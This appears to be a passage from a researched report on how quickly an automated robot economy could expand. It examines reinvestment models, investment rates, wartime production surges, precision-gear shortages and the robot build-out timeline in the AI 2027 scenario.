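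Unless the saving rate is quite low, it matters less than construction time. Saving more than 70% of GDP has no further effect, because the machinery and construction industries can't absorb it. Cutting investment to 50% adds only about two months. But even 30% is well above the current US investment rate, and at 20%, utilities take almost six years to double with no construction lag.

If consumption stayed at today's level, saving would pass 60% of output by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. People would be no poorer, but they would get none of the gains, and Binder doesn't think a real society would accept that for long. He therefore also models consumption rising steadily after the first year. The rise is delayed because several industries already send their whole surplus to consumers and would have nothing spare to support it sooner. In one of these cases, utilities double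 in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. Economies that invest 60% to 80% of their output overtake low-saving economies in consumption within a few years, and consume far more by year eight.

Binder's model lets the planner scrap offices, shops and houses and reuse their parts, but the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner, even if almost nothing is lost in the process. The gain is small because people are using most of those buildings, and a house is of little use for building a steel mill.

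### Who would have to believe what

Binder's planner knows from the first day that the robots work. Investors, companies and governments would have to decide whether to believe it.

The longer investors can leave their money in automated factories, the less confident they need to be that the factories will work. Suppose the investment grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.6 a year if the factories work and loses everything if they don't, while safer investments return 10% a year. Over one year, success multiplies the money by 1.82, so investors need to think success is at least 60% likely. Over four years, success multiplies it by 11, compared with 1.46 for the safer investment, so they need only 13% confidence. In practice, the required confidence would be higher because the 0.6 rate measures growth in the number of machines, which get cheaper as they multiply. It would be lower if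 failed factories could be sold for something. Patient investors could still reasonably invest years before most people were convinced.

A supplier of gears or transformers will build a new plant only if it believes orders will last long enough to pay for it. If it expects a short boom, it does better to raise prices without adding capacity. This problem, which the planner never faces, could easily add a year or more at the start of the changeover, especially for parts that only a few companies make.

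Governments would probably care more about their rivals, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but thinks it is very unlikely to stop it, because a country or an American state that allowed the factories would collect the profits that others refused.

In the one-equation version, if a country with 1% of world GDP invested 13% of its output in an autonomous sector, that sector would match the output of the present world economy in about 12 years. This assumes that the country can buy whatever it needs, but countries that wanted to stop it could refuse to sell it machine tools and chips. Binder's argument is therefore stronger for large economies that make most of their own equipment.

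### How much money that would take

Private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP. About 13% of GDP goes into physical capital, including houses. Binder treats this 13% as a rough ceiling on what the old economy could supply to the new sector, which would have no use for consumer goods and services. Reaching the ceiling would mean diverting all the resources that now go into new houses, shops, offices and ordinary factories. The ceiling is about $4 trillion a year at 2026 prices.

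AI spending is the best current example of investors moving money quickly. American spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about twice its 2009 to 2024 average of 1.3% (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts this at nearly three times the level of two years earlier, a doubling time of about 16 months.

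The next table puts these shares into the one-equation version, with $g$ at 0.6 and $v$ at 3, as if all the money went to an autonomous sector. The figures for China and the war are approximate.

| Spending | Share of GDP | Years until output would double |
|---|---|---|
| US computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells, average 2009–2024 | 1.3% | 8.2 |
| The same, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | 7.2 |
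| US investment in all physical capital | 13% | 4.5 |
| All US private investment | 18% | 4.0 |
| Chinese investment in recent years | about 40% | 2.8 |
| US military spending at its peak in the Second World War | about 40% | 2.8 |

None of the AI investment is going to a sector that can copy itself. Data centres don't make steel or machine tools, although they might supply the computing that such a sector would need. The AI boom is useful mainly as evidence of how fast investment can grow. If investment in an autonomous sector started at 2.5% of GDP and doubled every two years until it reached 13%, output would double after about six years, a year and a half later than if investment had started at 13%.

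Even that might be optimistic, because lenders and shareholders have started to hesitate at 2.5%. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than they generated in operating cash, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft's operating cash covered its spending. In a Bank of America survey from November 2026, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020.

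The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. They are now turning to outside money. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion with backing from chip-makers. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the big technology companies had already issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. It also reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, around 3.5% of American GDP.

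Customers seem less worried than shareholders. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Profits from robots would also be easier to check than profits from chatbots, because a factory owner can count what a machine makes in a month. If robots paid for themselves within months, the doubts would probably fade quickly. But the four companies are already close to the limit of what they can fund on their own, and 13% of GDP is more than five times what they plan to spend in 2026, so most of the money would have to come from pension funds, banks, foreign investors and governments.

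Governments have raised far more than this in wartime. American military spending reached about two-fifths of national output at its peak in the Second World War, and Britain's was higher. These figures show how much output a state can redirect for a few years when people accept rationing and controls, but war spending isn't a close comparison for reinvestment because tanks and shells don't produce more tanks and shells. China's investment rate is a better precedent, since the country has put around two-fifths of its output into roads, housing and factories for most of the past two decades, in peacetime. Together these cases suggest that the 50% in Binder's table is a plausible upper end for a government in a race, and that 30% is ambitious for a market economy.

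### Interest rates and machinery prices

If automated factories could return 50% a year, nobody would lend at 5%. Companies that wanted to build them would compete for savings until interest rates rose towards what the factories earned. Savers would also ask for more. In the same standard model that economists use to work out the best growth rate, the interest rate people need is

$$r = \rho + \eta c$$

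where $c$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ have the same meanings as in the formula for that growth rate. With $\rho$ at 0.01 and $\eta$ at 1.5, consumption growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 4%. Growth of 30% a year gives 46%, because people who expect to be much richer soon see little reason to save now.

High interest rates would redirect some resources to the new sector without a planner. A house that earns $20,000 a year in rent is worth about $400,000 to an investor at a rate of 5%, and $40,000 at 50%. Developers would stop building houses, and the crews, cement and steel would go to factories and power stations. Anyone who had to refinance a mortgage would suffer badly. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that people who lost their jobs to automation could neither repay nor refinance their debts, while energy and raw materials became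 more expensive. Governments might cap rates or protect borrowers, which would ease the harm but send less money to the new sector.

The same reasoning can be used to check what investors believe now. If they expected explosive growth soon, long-term interest rates adjusted for inflation should already have risen. The economist Basil Halperin has studied whether these rates can serve as an early sign of such a change. He discussed his paper on the economics podcast Empiricrafting, where one host found the argument convincing and the other remained unconvinced. Rates can serve as an early sign only if enough investors have thought about explosive growth and are willing to bet on it. Low rates could mean that investors consider it unlikely or distant, or that few of them have considered it.

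Machinery prices would rise along with interest rates. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machines and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. In the one-equation version, paying twice the price for machinery has the same effect as halving the investment, and delays the doubling by up to 14 months. The delay would be shorter in practice, because the sector would soon make its own machines and high prices would lead other machine-makers to expand.

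The AI boom already shows this on a small scale. Graphics chips and memory are in short supply, and Klein finds that companies further up the supply chain are investing more in response. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested memory chips as a good indication of what such a squeeze would look like. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft had the money but lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A build-out of automated factories would face many more such delays, since it would need nearly every kind of industrial equipment at once.

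### What the models leave out

Binder names two simplifications that work in opposite directions. He assumes a mature automated economy from the first day, but investors might wait before moving their money, and early construction would be slower while robot crews were still learning. He also starts from today's industries, although companies will probably have automated more and shifted towards making machinery by the time human-level AI arrives. He doesn't try to combine the two effects, because he considers the size of each at least as uncertain as the construction lags.

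In the one-equation version of the model, any wait before investors act delays the changeover by the length of the wait, and a 14-month wait delays it roughly as much as permanently halving investment. Binder thinks such waits will be short. He argues that AI workers would spread through the economy more as newly arrived skilled workers do than as cars or railways did, and that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. This is good evidence that waits will be short for software, which a company can adopt in an afternoon, but weaker evidence for steelworks and power stations.

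Automation that is already in place shortens the time. If the new sector began with capital $K_0$ instead of nothing, the formula would become

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(\frac{v + s/g}{K_0 + s/g}\right)$$

If the existing stock of automated factories and power stations, $K_0$, is worth 5% of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion, output doubles after 4.2 years instead of 4.5 when investors put in 13% of GDP, and after 6.8 years instead of 12.5 when they put in only 0.1%. The existing stock matters most when investors are cautious, because it replaces capital they would otherwise have to fund. Today's factories would count towards $K_0$ only if they could run and repair themselves without people, and very few can.

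## Evidence from past production surges and current supply chains

In the models of the changeover, industry can build whatever a planner or investor pays for, after a fixed lag. Past production surges help check this assumption because they show how fast real factories raised output once money was no longer the main obstacle. Denain and Rivière collected several such surges, then worked out which factories and parts a surge in robot production would need today.

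In their scenario, capable robots arrive suddenly and cause a demand shock, a large and rapid rise in what buyers will pay. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots helping to build robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are at work. Their figures therefore apply to the first few years after robots become capable, before robot-driven growth could take over.

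### Output after past demand shocks

For each case, Denain and Rivière compare yearly output growth before and after the shock. American fighter plane production multiplied by 1.25 a year before the shock and by 2.8 a year after it, a speed-up of 2.8 / 1.25, or about 2.2.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Speed-up | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
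| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 5.5 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5.5 months |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, and multiply the current annual growth factor of each kind of robot by it. Output of four-legged robots now doubles every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. A shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, a doubling time of five to seven months, compared with the five to eight months they report. For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones they report 10 to 16 months, though the same arithmetic produces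 a somewhat wider range of 8 to 20.

Multiplying the yearly multiple by a speed-up $r$ is the same as adding $\ln r$ to the continuous growth rate:

$$g_{\text{after}} = g_{\text{before}} + \ln r$$

So a shock adds between 0.34 and 0.79 a year to the growth rate, however fast the industry was already growing. That is a strong assumption for humanoids, which Denain and Rivière expect to be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year, when the shock arrives. Only American tank production was growing that fast before its shock, and its speed-up was 1.7, near the middle of the range.

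The humanoid calculation starts from an output of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If output then multiplies by 3.5 each year, it reaches about 9 million a year after three years, and if it multiplies by 5.5, it reaches about 34 million. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The same method gives 15 to 60 million four-legged robots a year and 150 to 600 million drones and wheeled robots a year.

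### Are these the right cases?

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out two of the six cases, synthetic rubber at 4.7 and drones at 1.2. If Denain and Rivière had used all six, their method would have given a range of 5 million to more than 300 million humanoids a year. The upper figure is implausible, and it shows how much one case can change the result when growth compounds for three years.

It is reasonable to exclude synthetic rubber from the comparison because American factories made almost none before the war, and growth from near zero is weak evidence of how fast an established industry can grow. Even with the government paying, the industry took four years to build. But humanoid production is also close to zero by manufacturing standards, so the same objection applies to the humanoid projection.

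The drone figure looks wrong for a different reason. At 1.32 times a year, output would take more than eight years to rise tenfold. But Denain and Rivière also report that production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, grew during the war from small workshops to a total of over 2 million drones a year. The 1.32 probably covers a wider class of drones, and the military surge accounts for only part of that class's output.

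All six are also cases in which output did surge, which biases the headline range upwards. A fairer sample would include products that buyers urgently wanted but could not get, such as the power transformers that utilities now wait years for. The study's notes cover satellites, weight-loss drugs and pandemic supplies as more distant comparisons, but the headline range is not based on them.

Other features bias the measured speed-up downwards, because part of the shock may already have happened in the "before" period. American tank production can hardly have grown 2.57 times a year in peacetime, so the "before" figure probably includes rearmament. Britain and France had also ordered more than 6,000 American planes by 1940 and paid for new factory space, which may have brought the aircraft expansion forward by about a year.

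Wartime governments could also do things that robot buyers could not. By the end of the war, the US government owned about 90% of the country's capacity to make aircraft, because the expansion was too large for the industry to finance and banks were reluctant to lend. Denain and Rivière acknowledge this, but point out that demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be far larger than any in their table. They don't claim to know which effect is bigger.

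Growth in a single product overstates how fast a whole economy could grow. The total weight of aircraft that American factories made rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling every ten months. From 1938 to 1943, all American manufacturing tripled, a doubling time of a little over three years. Aircraft makers could grow so fast because they drew workers, metal and subcontractors from other industries, which a whole economy can't do. The doubling time for all manufacturing is close to that of the first doubling in Binder's changeover model, although he measures electricity and other utilities, and the American economy of 1938 had many idle workers to draw on.

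### How long a new factory takes

Until new factories open, robot output can't rise much above its existing trend. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if budget is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so American and European robot makers would do better to refit car plants, which takes six to ten months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months.

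Louisville is a favourable comparison, since Ford was still making cars there. The aircraft engines Ford made during the war might be a better one. About nine-tenths of the tools for that work had to be new. At Willow Run, its bomber plant, Ford produced almost nothing for two years. It also had to expand 7,500 inconsistent drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Construction was seldom the slow part of wartime production. Some factories went up in as little as 30 days, but nearly every type of aircraft took over a year to get from the fifth plane to the five-hundredth.

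Denain and Rivière estimate floor space from Agility's RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet. At 60% of its target output, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles at car plants. At RoboFab's density, 10 million humanoids a year would need 110 million square feet, which they equate to about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and training the operators could overlap with construction.

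The RoboFab figure depends on a target that Agility hasn't reached. At the 150 to 500 robots a year Agility makes now, the same output would need at least twelve times as much space. The estimate is therefore effectively one for car plants, and it assumes that humanoids will be about as easy to assemble as cars.

That assumption greatly affects how many robots converted car plants could make. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so if a plant made as many humanoids as cars in the same floor space, 10 million humanoids a year would take up about a ninth of the industry's floor space. Counting by weight suggests far more robots, because a car weighs as much as twenty or more humanoids. In the online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, an essay by Benjamin Todd, a reader objected that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, and that people would still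 want cars. Both points are reasons to count by floor space.

### The shortage of precision gears

Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. Supplies of bearings, batteries, wiring and small motion sensors would also be enough for ten or a hundred times today's robot output. Precision reducers are in the shortest supply.

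An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and a joint that reduces speed and increases force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. If it turns the joint once for every hundred turns of the motor, it multiplies the force nearly a hundredfold. The gears must have almost no play between them, or the robot's hand would wobble, so makers cut the parts to be accurate to within micrometres.

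A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and Denain and Rivière base their estimate on a fairly simple model without dexterous hands.

| Type of reducer | Typical joint | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids that supply could equip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thigh | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrist, finger | about 12 million | 12 (implied) | 1 million |

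The world's supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the 2025 output, if robot makers could buy all of them, but other machines use reducers too. If humanoid output keeps doubling every six months, it would reach that ceiling after about five doublings, around the start of 2028.

Four-legged robots use the same gears. The study's ceiling of 750,000 four-legged robots a year implies that each one uses four planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière expect production to reach 500,000 four-legged robots and 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 without any shock. That would require 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now. Suppliers would therefore have to expand before the surge began, unless designers found a way to use cheaper gears.

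IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* estimates that a humanoid needs about as many components as four industrial arms. An arm usually has six joints, so four arms have 24, close to the 22 reducers in the table. Factories installed about 500,000 arms in 2023. Diverting all their parts would equip 125,000 humanoids, a quarter of the ceiling that Denain and Rivière calculate from all reducers, including those used in other machinery. The usable supply in the short run probably lies between the two.

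Robots with better hands would need more reducers, so today's supply would equip fewer of them. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. If the extra reducers were all strain wave gears, today's supply would equip about 210,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than the rest, and existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make them. However, warehouses and light factories may not need such hands, and better software has often made up for simple hardware. The American company Physical Intelligence, for instance, has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers.

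Denain and Rivière don't expect the shortage to last in its present form. Making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip plant. Chinese suppliers accept lower margins than the established Japanese firms, invest aggressively and are close to their customers. On current expansion plans, output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million.

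Other parts would run short soon after the reducers. Current supplies of torque sensors and of the high-resolution encoders that measure a joint's position would each equip 1.25 million humanoids a year. The supply of planetary roller screws, which push limbs in a straight line, would equip 1.5 million, and the supply of servo motors about 4.5 million. These are probably underestimates, because public data on manufacturing is scarce. Even so, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about eight times today's supply of torque sensors and twenty times today's supply of planetary reducers, so a surge would depend on several small industries growing at once.

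Many of those industries are in China, which produces up to 90% of the permanent magnets in rotary actuators, about 40% of precision bearings and sensors, and about 30% of power electronics, according to McKinsey estimates in Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*. Without Chinese parts, Tesla's Optimus would cost nearly three times as much. Eleven forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect Chinese firms to ship about two-thirds of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. The world totals are therefore a poor guide to how fast the United States or Europe could expand if China restricted exports.

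### Projected output at the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the factory and parts estimates into yearly production rates for the end of 2030, three years after their assumed shock.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

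Making more than 15 million humanoids would require production to go unusually well, especially for reducers, and the robots would probably be simple. Drone production can increase faster because makers can assemble drones without large purpose-built factories, as Ukrainian makers did, and because propellers, the scarcest drone part, are easier to make than reducers.

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from past surges mainly because building factories takes a year. If output follows its old trend through 2028 and speeds up only in 2029 and 2030, the earlier calculation gives 6 to 15 million a year instead of 9 to 34 million. The lower range almost exactly matches the span from "plausible" to "unusually well". The supply of planetary reducers independently sets a similar limit, because 30 million humanoids would need sixty times as many as today and the most optimistic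 expansion is thirtyfold, enough for about 15 million.

The rows of the table are harder to achieve together than separately. At six planetary reducers per humanoid and four per four-legged robot, the middle column would need 62 to 120 million reducers, or 21 to 40 times today's output. Much of that range exceeds the thirtyfold expansion. If both kinds of robot were in heavy demand, makers would have to build fewer of each or design around the shortage.

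Humanoid production could reach the "clearly achievable" range, the least ambitious estimate, with little or no shock. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 in the ordinary course of business, according to Fortune (2026). With output roughly doubling each year, that implies a rate of about 1.6 million a year by December, which is inside the range. The bank also expects 10 million a year by 2035, a level that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 after a shock. By this comparison, the shock brings humanoid production forward by about five years. The gain would be larger under Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 500,000 for 2030.

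The starting figure of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 now looks reasonable or slightly low. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reported that Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for Chinese shipments this year from 28,000 to 50,000. By November, China expected to make over 100,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Output would then have to double only once in the next year and a half to reach 200,000. Starting from 400,000 instead would bring each later level forward by five to seven months, if the supply of parts kept up.

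Headlines about individual makers can be misleading. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, doubled its cumulative output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks. That pace would come to 130,000 a year if it lasted, but these are small personal robots that start at about $3,000 and go to homes, shops and schools. AgiBot took three months to go from 5,000 robots to 10,000, and about three months to go from 15,000 in June to 20,000 in September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. It was making about 20,000 a year in both periods, with no sign of acceleration.

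Current sales are also weak evidence about the demand that the scenario assumes, because most buyers still don't use humanoids for productive work. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer of Agility, told IEEE Spectrum that demand is a bigger problem than manufacturing. On her view, the main uncertainty is whether the demand shock will happen, and how fast factories could respond is a later question.

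Even the plausible production rates would not automate the physical economy by 2030. If each humanoid does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, making 10 million a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers annually, while billions of people do physical work. With ordinary managers in charge, full automation would come well over three years after capable robots arrive.

### If robots and AI planners helped

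Robots could shorten that gap by building factories, making parts and generating data to train better robots. Denain and Rivière expect this to speed up production after the first few waves of robots. Their staffing figures suggest why it would not happen sooner. At 10 million humanoids a year, construction and final assembly would employ at most 160,000 people. They could be replaced by 40,000 robots, about ten weeks of production at the rate Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. But 160,000 workers are few enough for employers to hire, so replacing them with robots would remove no bottleneck.

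During the Second World War, American aircraft makers were first short of factories and machine tools, then of materials, partly because of hoarding. Labour became the main shortage last, after employment at airframe makers had risen from 59,000 to 939,000 in three years. If a robot surge followed the same order, extra robot workers would bring the largest gains late, when the surge had spread to mines, foundries and parts makers and labour was scarce.

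Robot crews could save time earlier by building factories around the clock. But even factories that appeared instantly would only restore the lost year, and would raise output at the end of 2030 by the same 1.4 to 2.2 times. Forecasters also don't expect such crews soon. On Metaculus, 16 people estimate that general-purpose robots will first be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. Their forecast doesn't assume the leap in ability that Denain and Rivière do, which would presumably bring the date forward.

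The effect of AI planners is harder to judge, because no past surge had them. Much of the wartime delay came from mental work, such as redrawing plans, designing tools and breaking jobs into steps that newcomers could learn. Design of nearly every aircraft that the United States made in large numbers had begun before June 1940, and most types took two or three years from the start of design to the fifth plane. AI could plausibly shorten the design work a great deal. It would speed up testing less, and casting, machining and installing equipment less still. The production records don't separate these stages, so they can't show how much of the delay would remain.

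In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter suggested multiplying wartime rates by perhaps five to allow for superintelligence. If everything went five times as fast, a three-year build-up would take about seven months, and a Chinese factory could be built in five to eight weeks. Another online commenter guessed that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 200,000 a year, output would have to double every month, more than five times as fast as in any case in the table. Neither commenter gave a calculation of what superintelligence would speed up.

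Larger demand might speed up production less than it seems. States at war already paid almost any price, and more money would have bought little beyond what they had already ordered. A market for robots that could do any manual job would also draw on nearly every supplier at once, so makers of humanoids would compete with builders of power stations and chip plants for the same machine tools. Total output could then grow faster than in wartime while output of each product grew more slowly. A state might set the priorities instead of the market. On Metaculus, 21 forecasters give a 60% chance that a government or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. That sum is about two-thirds of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026.

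## Dated scenarios of a robot economy

Denain and Rivière leave AI planners out of their projections, and Binder's model includes one but gives no date for when it starts work. Scenario writers, by contrast, describe who directs the building and name the months in which it happens. In the most widely read of these scenarios, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put the main robot build-out in 2028. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group run by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario.

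### A million robots a month by the end of 2028

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By December 2027 it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, but little has changed in factories. Kokotajlo said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI companies want to automate their own research first. Most people would therefore still have their present jobs when superintelligence arrived, and only then would the slowness of physical work hold AI back.

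In 2028 the United States and China, each alarmed by the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a phase of AI-directed human labour. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones make a million new robots a month.

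A fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, but the zones grow faster because they can buy steel, machine tools and old equipment from the human economy instead of making everything themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect these purchases to matter less as the robot economy grows, because its needs will exceed what the human economy can supply. Asked in an interview how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay things, Kokotajlo answered, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027."

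The scenario splits into two endings late in 2027, when OpenBrain either keeps racing or slows down to make its AI safe. The slowdown ending gives more detail about where the robots come from. American factories build about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts converting factories in February 2028. The robots include humanoids, vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and many are new kinds of stationary machine tools.

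The estimate assumes that a converted car plant would make one robot for each car it used to make. At that ratio, making a million robots a month would require converting the entire American car industry.

The two endings are slightly inconsistent on timing. In the slowdown ending, robot output is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028, half a year earlier than in the racing ending, even though superintelligence arrives four months later. The writers finished the racing ending first, which may explain the mismatch. The story dates events more precisely than its reasoning supports.

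### Where the yearly doubling comes from

In an appendix called "Robot economy doubling times", Kokotajlo and colleagues list things that already grow or reproduce and judge where a robot economy's doubling time would fall among them, rather than using a model.

| Reference point | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World economy today | about 20 years |
| China during its fastest growth | under 10 years |
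| A car factory, judged by the weight of its cars | under a year |
| Plants and insects | sometimes weeks |
| Algae | half a day |

Only the car factory involves a calculation. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 cars a year, which at two tons each weigh 1.5 million tons. The writers have no weight for the building, so they borrow the Empire State Building's, which is 365,000 tons for 2.77 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh

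$$\frac{365{,}000}{2.77} \times 4.5 \approx 593{,}000 \text{ tons}$$

and would produce its own weight in cars in 593,000 / 1,500,000 = 0.4 years, or just under five months. A skyscraper needs stronger supports than a factory, so the real plant is probably lighter and the time shorter. The writers conclude only that a factory can do this in less than a year, and that a robot economy run by superintelligence perhaps could too.

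The calculation leaves out production before the parts reach the plant. Other factories make the steel, glass, tyres and battery cells that account for nearly all of a car's weight. If the mines, steelworks and parts makers that supply the plant weighed four times as much as the plant, the whole chain would take two years to produce its own weight. That is close to the 2.1 years that Davidson and Hadshar get for American manufacturing using dollar values. Weight is also a crude measure of effort, since a ton of precision machinery takes more work to make than a ton of cars.

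With the one-year construction lag used in the earlier payback estimates, the two figures become doubling times of about nine months and two years. "About a year" is between them, closer to the optimistic figure.

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues also isn't independent of the estimates from robot prices, since they write that they basically agree with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which bases its treatment on the payback time of a robot worker. Davidson and Hadshar's later estimate of a doubling time of about a year comes from the same research group as that paper. By their count, the world's robots took six years to double most recently, so all of these forecasts assume growth about six times as fast.

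The biological rows are meant to suggest how fast growth could eventually become. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, so a collection of machines should in principle be able to do the same. He thought doubling every few hours was also possible, but said it might get harder for larger things. The appendix describes a faster hypothetical case, something like algae that spreads across the oceans in two months. The arithmetic is sound, since covering the oceans from a single cell ten micrometres across would take about 82 doublings, or six weeks at two doublings a day. But real algae stop growing when they run out of nutrients, and nobody knows how to make an organism of this kind that builds machinery.

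Growth in the story itself is far slower than these speeds. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe economic growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold, over a few years. If the economy started with a doubling time of 20 years, it would then double about every seven and a half months.

### Five times wartime speed

The doubling time applies to the zones once they are running. The speed of the first year is based on a separate guess that superintelligence could convert the economy about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War.

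In the interview, Kokotajlo explained the guess for the starting rate by pointing to American aircraft production in the Second World War and to Ukraine's drone production, which he thought had risen from perhaps a few hundred a year to several million. He explained the speed-up by arguing that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other very capable industrialists, human ability has not hit a natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That implies a speed-up of at least four times, and the team settled on about five. They had also heard Nvidia's chief executive say that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, but they discounted the claim heavily.

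Wartime records provide a check on whether a fivefold speed-up would produce a million robots a month. At five times the speed, the 64-fold wartime rise in American aircraft output would have taken one year instead of five. The same rise from the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027 gives 12.8 million a year, slightly more than a million a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't make this calculation, and their robots include much more than humanoids, but their speed-up and production figure are at least consistent with each other.

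Given more time, a human-run surge could also come close to the robot output in AI 2027. The scenario reaches 12 million robots a year in one year, while Denain and Rivière's plausible range of 5 to 10 million humanoids takes three years. If every robot in the scenario were a humanoid, AI planners would have to expand production about three times as fast as Denain and Rivière expect of ordinary managers, which is less than the fivefold speed-up AI 2027 assumes.

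A million robots a month means little without knowing what kind of robots they are. Makers of robot vacuum cleaners already produce more than that. If the robots were simple humanoids, precision gears would be the hardest part to supply. Twelve million humanoids a year would need 72 million planetary reducers, 24 times what the world makes now, and suppliers would have one year to reach that output. If only a third of the robots were humanoids, the increase would be eightfold.

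The interviewer objected that regulation and other ordinary obstacles would slow growth. Kokotajlo replied that the wartime economies faced these obstacles too, so the starting rate already includes them, and that sceptics should name a specific bottleneck that superintelligence could not get round. He had looked into several minerals that people suggested as bottlenecks and found none serious enough.

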